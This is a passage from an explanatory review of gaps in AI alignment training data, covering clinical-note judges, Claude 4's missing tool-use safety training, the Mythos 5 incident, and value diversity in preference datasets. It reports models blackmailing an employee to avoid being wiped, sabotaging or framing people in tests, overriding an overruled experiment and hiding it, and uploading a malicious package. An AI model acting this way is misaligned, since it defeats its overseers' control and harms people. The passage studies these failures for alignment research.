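| Best scoring judge of the eight | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge of the eight | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Fox and colleagues point out that a person and an optimiser, GEPA, arrived at the same procedure separately. The pipeline is the stronger evidence that the procedure works, because a plain prompt that did not mention listing facts matched GEPA's prompt on the paired omission test. Both scored 0.67 with the same reasoning budget. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also support a good rule for flagging single notes.

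The pipeline might also have an unfair advantage because it resembles the process that built the test notes. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-checking method with separately written prompts scored about as well on the paired test. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was a co-author of the study, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' decisions.

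The pipeline is weak at detecting added or altered content, where its paired score was lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges. An invented examination does not remove any fact from the note, so a check for missing facts would not catch it. A developer who used the pipeline would still need a second judge to look for additions and alterations.

### Real notes and repeated facts

Fox and colleagues also ran the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, of which 87 had a verified omission. The pipeline caught 51.7% of those 87, but also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no fault. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the audit missed, since the pipeline found about twice as many facts absent from each real note as from each test note. After they reset the single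 prompt's threshold on these notes, it caught 32.2% of the 87, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but the note restates it elsewhere. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's assessment still cites. The pipeline's rule caught none of the 57 test notes of this kind. The single prompt caught four, or 7.0%, which is about its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

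Whether a judge should flag these notes is debatable, because the fact is still there. Fox and colleagues argue that it should, since in 55 of 61 such pairs the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look. Even so, these omissions lose the least information. A similar problem could affect the judging of alignment data. A judge that only checks whether a subject appears would accept one passing mention of whistleblowing, even if no example required the model to decide what to do about it.

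### Whether people have the same weakness

Omissions may be no harder for human reviewers to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. If that pattern is general, the gap in detection between the two kinds of error is specific to machine judges rather than inherent in reviewing.

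The comparison is loose, because those physicians had a different task and Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own notes. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot because they have to notice what is absent. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment also missed most of the omissions, so adding a human reviewer would not be enough to make a set of notes complete.

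### What a dataset lacks

Developers could use the same method on a single piece of alignment data, with the user's message in place of the transcript. For the nurse whose colleague skips hand-washing, a model could list everyone the message mentions, then check whether the answer considers each of them. If the nurse never mentions the patients, the list may leave them out too.

The method is harder to extend to a whole dataset. A transcript records everything said in a consultation, so a model can list the facts without imagining them. No such record exists of the moral situations a model will face. A developer's written principles can supply some entries, but a principle about honesty does not list specific cases, such as a child asking whether a dead pet is coming back. An auditor first has to find or build a reference list, and the audit will miss any kind of situation not on it.

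## The tool-use situations missing from Claude 4's safety training

The safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, lacked a whole kind of tool-use situation. Anthropic found the gap after the trained models misbehaved in tests and its researchers traced the problem back to the data, not by checking the data against a reference list.

### The blackmail tests

In one of these tests, which used fictional people and companies, a model reads and answers a company's emails with the stated goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

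Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment, because the model acts as an agent, using tools such as email instead of only talking to a user. Kutasov and colleagues measured it with three "honeypots", scenarios in which the model can reach its goal unethically. In two of them, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over all three.

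Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment while training was under way. Its *System Card* (2025) was also Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Several problems came up, including agentic misalignment.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding this behaviour by mistake.
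2. Other training, such as training for skills, was generalising badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, so the model had not learned how to act in these scenarios and fell back on habits from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text.

The first two would be errors of commission, and the third is an error of omission. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

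Item-by-item judging could not have found this gap, because each chat could be a sound example by itself. A count would have shown that almost none of the examples involved tools, but only if someone had thought to do one. Anthropic presumably knew that its data was mostly chat, but it had no reason to think this mattered until it saw how the models behaved.

### Evidence for the gap

Kutasov and colleagues think a model in an unfamiliar situation reverts to its pretraining habits. On this account, Claude treats the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, and in much science fiction an AI turns on people.

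To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other, randomly chosen names than when the scenario called it Claude. This suggests that its safety training was partly tied to a character called Claude and carried over less well to an AI with another name. But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. The result also isn't direct evidence about tools.

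A second experiment changed the habits a model had learned in pretraining. The researchers trained a base model, one that has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, and then on general chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved less in the honeypots than one trained without the stories, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

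The third piece of evidence comes from a smaller version of the alignment training that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a Haiku-class model (Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line). Agentic misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. This counts against the first explanation but is weaker evidence about the second, because the run concentrated on alignment data and not on training for skills.

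The most direct test of the missing situations used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good behaviour. The original tasks were mostly harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and a longer, more varied system prompt. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Mixing these tasks with the originals made honeypot scores improve faster, an effect the researchers call "small but significant". Because they added the tools and new system prompts together, the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

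There is fairly good evidence of a gap in Claude 4's safety training, but weaker evidence that the gap was specifically about tools. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a controlled test, which would train two copies of the model that differed only in whether their safety data included agents using tools. Most of their evidence shows that certain remedies work, and a remedy can work without supplying what was originally missing.

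Other developers' models also behave differently when they have tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and a program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected patient data. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

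Qwen3-14B had the largest gap. It refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls for 52% of the same requests when it had tools. Command R 7B had the smallest gap, partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The design follows Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), which describes a model that told the user it had to comply with data protection rules while calling tools to query and export clinical data with forbidden settings. A judge that read only the model's message to the user would have approved that response.

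These results fit Anthropic's explanation, but they do not establish the cause. Gupta and colleagues did not vary the models' training data. Their prompts also differed in wording, because the versions with tools asked for specific tools by name.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fill the gap directly by having Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the honeypots. They sampled responses and used a judge to keep the ones where the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) cut its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

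Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses during ordinary training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. If so, the preference model had the same gap that the data was supposed to fill.

The researchers got much better results by changing how the responses were written. While sampling, they added an instruction to the system prompt, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI agents and avoid deception, and they removed it before training. The responses now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, and the best instruction reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

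Two published transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, sampled without the added instruction, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It analyses the repair job and the rival's safety record at length, then declines the sabotage in one sentence. In the other, sampled with the instruction, an AI could alter performance data to look better than a competitor. It notes that this would be falsifying records, considers its duty of transparency, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

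The judge would accept both, because its task was only to check whether the assistant took the bait. The missing reasoning was an omission within the response, the smallest of the three kinds.

The 15% result counts against the simplest version of Anthropic's explanation. If the only problem had been a lack of scenarios like the honeypots, training on 10,000 of them should have helped more. The training data apparently had to explain why an action was wrong, as well as show an assistant avoiding it.

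### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative, since the model may score well only because it has learned to handle that type of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of advice conversations, like those Lowet and Kurzeja later generated, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks.

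In one transcript, a power grid's head of cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act more freely. Humans must currently approve any measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to pick a new threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the grid's operators and leadership, and suggests ways to speed up approvals without removing them.

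The pipeline had six steps: dividing the constitution into sections, generating scenarios, drafting each prompt, improving the prompt, drafting a response, and revising the response to better fit the relevant section. The researchers used Sonnet 4 for this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.

Three million tokens of this advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues also made versions of the advice data that skipped either the prompt rewrite or the final response rewrite, to see which steps mattered.

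| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered by a judge (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
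| Advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Skipping the prompt rewrite changed the result by no more than the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite removed almost all of the benefit. The scenarios were the same kind with or without the final rewrite, so coverage of situations cannot explain the difference between 19% and 1%.

The final rewrite could add missing reasoning to a response, which the judge's filter could not do. The reviser also had a section of the constitution to compare the response with. As with the clinical notes, a reference from outside the item made the omission easier to correct.

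### Whether principles can replace missing situations

The advice data had no tools and never put the AI itself in a dilemma, but training on it fixed most of the misbehaviour in scenarios that had both. This is a serious objection to the idea that a dataset must cover every kind of situation. If models apply principles learned in some situations to others, many gaps in the data are harmless, and finding them all would waste effort. Kutasov and colleagues point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave.

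Several other results support the objection. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on the near-copies did not improve results on that assessment, even with 85 million tokens. All these models started from Sonnet 4, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not mention the blackmail scenarios. Models that began reinforcement learning with this advantage kept it throughout the run. *Model Spec Midtraining* used a similar approach to help models generalise from a single principle in a specification to the rest of it.

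Generalisation depends heavily on the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the data was the cause.

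Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail score may also be misleading. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, quoted by software developer and blogger Simon Willison, reports that both models often said they thought they were being tested. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how Haiku 4.5 would behave in a similar real situation.

The advice data also provides little evidence about gaps that nobody has noticed. As in Lowet and Kurzeja's version, the generator started from a description of the behaviour that the data should counteract. The data generalised to scenarios it did not contain, but only after researchers had noticed the failure and aimed the data at it.

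### Failures that remain

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tests models from several companies on new scenarios written to look for other failures. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI laboratory. It has objected that an experiment could harm the welfare of the AI involved, and the project's leader has overruled it.

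Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. All four models told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined this scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so these rates do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. They do not trace the behaviour to anything missing from the training data. But the results show that good behaviour in the original scenarios did not extend to every new one.

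It would help to know in advance which gaps generalisation will fill. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* tests whether this is possible. The researchers trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Claude's constitution, and measured how each round of training changed the model's adherence to 66 values. Each test scenario forced a choice between two values.

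When adherence to a value rises, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. For example, suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on fairness raises this to 80%. The training has closed half of the remaining gap, so the score is

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

When adherence falls, the score is negative, and −1 means that the model no longer follows the value at all.

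The researchers then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted the scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values did better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this kind of measure was 0.89.

A developer can't tell from a list of principles which ones the model will learn without examples. Training on one value may have little effect on another that sounds similar, and it can weaken other values. Examining the model's internals gives a better but still rough indication, so developers would have to train and test the model to be confident that a particular omission was harmless.

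### Training left out of Claude Mythos 5

In 2026, Anthropic partly attributed a serious incident to training it had left out. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository from which most Python software is installed. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

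In its assessment of the incident in September 2026, Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause of this biased reasoning, but concluded that removing some alignment training "likely did contribute" to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. The missing training included tasks that were impossible to complete because of a legitimate obstacle. The model earned a reward only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle.

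Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 both with and without early versions of these tasks. It released the model trained without them because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. So Anthropic omitted the tasks deliberately, but it underestimated the effect of leaving them out.

A later experiment comes closer to a controlled test than anything reported for Claude 4. Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from partway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with more of the alignment tasks. A model grader then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with more alignment tasks 2.8. Training for the released model also included a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the tasks may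 not account for the whole difference.

Errors of commission probably contributed too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour to flawed training tasks, especially those that a model can cheat on or can't solve honestly. When Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them, it flagged more than 10% for problems like these. Checking tasks one at a time can find such faults.

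Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 showed only a slight decline in alignment between the two versions, within the normal variation between training runs. None of those tests included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real. Testing a model's behaviour can reveal gaps that reading its training data misses, but someone still has to think of the situation to test. Anthropic found the gap in Claude 4 because its researchers had already written a scenario in which an AI could blackmail someone.

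## Viewpoints absent from the answers people are asked to choose between

When people judge alignment data, a model usually writes up to four answers to a prompt and a person picks the best one. People often know about viewpoints that the model leaves out, but picking an answer doesn't let them add those viewpoints.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply about how healing takes time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious person can only pick the best of those. The dataset then records that the person preferred one secular reply to three others, but not that they wanted something else.

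### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, began with a small study of about 200 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of the options suited them, and for four prompts they wrote their own answers. The researchers used the results to choose two dimensions of values to focus on in a much larger survey.

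Both dimensions come from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's analysis of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, equality, the environment and having a say in decisions.

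For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to vary a particular kind of value. The researchers selected these three by hand, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. The two dimensions above accounted for 70% of the prompts.

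A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Scores clustered around the middle, but every country had many people in each of the four combinations of values. People varied much more within countries than between them.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. To compare the models with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both dimensions. Only 41% did, and the other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

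The same gap appeared in sets of four answers, the number that annotators usually choose from. Zhang and colleagues report that 60–80% of sets had no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models imply slightly different figures, with 85% of sets lacking a traditional answer and 70% lacking a survival-oriented one.

The 41% figure is rough. It leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as the other models, so that side had two of the four options. But this left few choices per person. A typical American would have made about 14 on the two dimensions together, and only five or six would remain. With so few, chance alone would make people's scores look more varied than their values are. The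 default's popularity also suggests that many people were content with the answers models usually write.

The judge could have made the models look more alike than they were. It almost always had to place an answer on one side or the other, so a reply unrelated to religion or tradition might still count as secular-rational.

### Asking for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues tried several temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in a model's answers. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and raising it is a common way to get more varied answers. But a model can reword an answer many times without changing the values it expresses. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times with "Of course!" and a question about what was on the user's mind.

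Temperature matters more in some other tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models' ideas for using everyday objects with people's. They found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled the share of people's ideas that models came close to, but another group of people still came close to far more of them.

Using several models doesn't make a rare viewpoint more likely to appear if they all express it equally rarely. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional. The chance that a set of four includes at least one traditional answer is then 1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴, or about 15%, which matches the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. The chance is the same whether the four answers come from one model or from four models that each write traditional answers 4% of the time.

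To remedy this, they had one model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In ordinary sampling, the model writes each answer without seeing the others.

With this instruction, GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user became more varied. One suggested spending just five minutes on the task, since starting is often the hardest part. Another said that life isn't all about productivity and that a conversation can be valuable in itself.

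Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. If each separate answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including one. It would need more if the chance varied from prompt to prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and compared three sources of answers: Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary sampling, the 21 older models that supplied PRISM's original answers, and Llama with the new instruction. A GPT-4o judge then picked the answer in each set that best fitted a target value, imitating an annotator who always wants, for example, traditional answers.

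The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised training on the chosen answers and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. Each figure is how often the trained model beat the original on the target value, so 50% means no change.

| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, four differing answers |
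|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

When all four answers are secular, an annotator who wants a traditional one can only pick the least secular, which teaches the model very little. Using answers from 21 models instead of one made little difference. Training on differing answers worked better than training on the 21-model data in 31 of 32 comparisons, across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. Differing answers also helped models learn the values they already favoured, probably because the sets now included something to reject.

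### What the remedy shows and where it falls short

The models could write the missing answers but rarely did so by default, much as the model in the arithmetic experiments could finish types of solution that it seldom started. The models' defaults also varied by language, with some shifting towards traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

The remedy also weakens the earlier conclusion that someone must know what is missing before they can ask for it. The instruction did not mention religion, family or security, yet it produced answers about them. A general request for variety can therefore fill some gaps that nobody has named. But someone had to decide that the answers should differ in their values, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer.

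Zhang and colleagues could measure that 40% only because they had chosen the two dimensions beforehand. They acknowledge that these dimensions don't capture all the ways people's preferences differ, and they regard their negative result as stronger than their positive one. If ordinary sampling misses two of the broadest differences in human values, it probably misses narrower ones too. Success on the same two dimensions is weaker evidence that the remedy works for others.

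Relying on a model judge is another limitation. In the training experiment, the judge's labels matched the researchers' about 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models learned what the judge classified as traditional values. The comparison between the three sources of answers is still fair because they all had the same judge.

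Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message in each conversation, people chose between three differing answers and one default answer, all written by Llama 3.3 70B.

This dataset has gaps too. Llama also wrote the 1,146 preset prompts and was instructed to avoid subjects including politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. The last of these could include prompts about grief, like the one in the researchers' example. Annotators also wrote prompts, which may have filled some of these gaps. But all annotators needed to know some English, so the dataset may not reflect the preferences of people who speak none.

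### Whether another company's model is an independent check

The 21 models in the survey comparison came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and nearly all of them leaned the same way in English. A developer who used a second company's model to fill gaps in the first model's data might therefore get more answers with the same leaning.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar overlap in other kinds of writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar these were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Some models used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o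 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

Part of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the original answers and found that two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Some convergence remained after they allowed for this, with pairs of answers passing Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

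*Artificial Hivemind* also does not compare models with people. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time usually compare it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have used this metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting human writing.

They repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also made many rare comparisons, such as to a glacier or a calligrapher. Most of the variety came from answers that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such answers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models show more range when they write several alternatives together.

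Asking for originality had a less clear effect. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers a model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth is roughly

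*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation. For these three judges, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Kohli (2026) similarly found, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine models from seven families were together worth about two independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on the same 51, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

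Adding a judge from a second company may still add some independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models from the same developer, although Hossain and colleagues found little difference between judges from the same company and judges from different ones. In their tests, weaker open models shared few errors with the leading ones. A panel of six leading judges was equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five of the weaker models raised that to 3.8. The accuracy of majority voting rose only slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%.

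All three studies measured wrong verdicts on questions or answers that the judges could see. They did not test whether judges from different companies also overlook the same missing viewpoints, but this is plausible because what models write overlaps.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

A dataset may need fewer kinds of answers if each answer includes several viewpoints. A reply to the grieving user could mention both faith and time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that alignment training reduces variety between answers largely because it filters out unhelpful material and produces longer answers that combine several views.

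*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls an answer Overton-pluralistic if it includes the whole range of reasonable responses. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, OvertonBench, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the US and gave each three of 60 contested questions.

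Participants first wrote their own view, then rated how well answers from eight models represented it. They also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The model's score was the average share of viewpoints its answers covered.

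The researchers found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views.

The eight models scored 0.39 on average. The score rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models covered it. Using several models therefore helped considerably, but still left almost a third of the viewpoints uncovered.

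A viewpoint can count as uncovered even when the answer includes it, because people may give a low rating if the answer mentions their view too briefly or gives equal space to views they reject. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a related problem in the automated version of the test, where a model predicts people's ratings. The model has to estimate whether one user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which can favour answers that take a single side.

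Coverage can also depend on what the user says. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions and reports that models include fewer viewpoints once a user reveals their belief. Alignment data with only neutral questions would not show this drop.

OvertonBench improves on asking people to choose between model-written answers because participants write their own views before they see any answers. Its reference list of viewpoints therefore comes from people and can include views that no model produced. But the list depends on who takes part, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. All the participants were English speakers in the US, so a model could leave out a view common elsewhere without losing any points.

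## Generating value conflicts from a list of 3,307 values

Counting examples for each value does not reveal missing value conflicts, even in a dataset made entirely of conflicts. Suppose a team writes 500 conversations that set honesty against privacy and 500 that set autonomy against safety. Each of the four values appears 500 times, but four values make six pairs, and the dataset contains only two of them. It has no conversation that sets honesty against autonomy, such as one in which a patient who doesn't want to know their prognosis asks a question whose honest answer would reveal it.

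A list of *n* values has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With a short list, a team can count the cases for every pair. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presents 50 clinical cases involving four values and reports how many put each of the six pairs in conflict. The most common pair, autonomy and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), appears in 28 cases, and the rarest, justice and nonmaleficence, in 12.

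In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict in two popular preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project that gathered public input, and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses followed each principle better. At least two principles favoured different responses in only 15–20% of the response pairs.

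That figure depends on the answers as well as the situations. If both answers to a question reveal a friend's secret, the measure may miss the conflict between honesty and privacy. An overall percentage also doesn't show which of the 210 possible pairs of principles occur.

### Where the list came from

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, paired values from a list of 3,307 to look for problems in the specifications that developers train models to follow. The list has 5,466,471 possible pairs, and they drew 150,000 of them at random. Each value appeared in about 91 pairs on average, so the sample was almost certain to include every value, but it left out about 97% of the pairs.

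Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) compiled the list in *Values in the Wild*. They sampled 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required significant interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in Claude's answers. For example, if a user complained that their role at work was a poor match and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

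Human reviewers found that the labels fit the conversations 98.8% of the time. But this check can't reveal values the model failed to label.

"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%. Random pairing gives a rare value such as "filial piety" the same chance of being picked as "helpfulness". A model that invented conflicts without a list would probably keep returning to the common values.

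The figure of 2.7% understates the coverage because many of the values overlap, such as "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy". Huang and colleagues grouped the values into 266 clusters, which make 35,245 pairs. If the clusters were equal in size, 150,000 random draws would miss only about 1.4% of those pairs. The measured coverage of the same sample therefore depends heavily on how finely the reference list divides the values.

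Whether a model needs separate examples for "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy" depends on how well it generalises from one to the other. The similarity of the labels may not indicate this, since how similar two values' descriptions were barely predicted generalisation in the experiments on values from Claude's constitution.

### From pairs of values to disagreement scores

Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the scenarios. Each prompt contained two values and instructions to write a user's question that would force an assistant to trade one off against the other. One scenario, for "task adherence" and "business optimization", was a request for a paragraph with no caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. This request also raises a question of honesty, which neither value covers, so a scenario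 can involve more conflicts than the one between its two assigned values.

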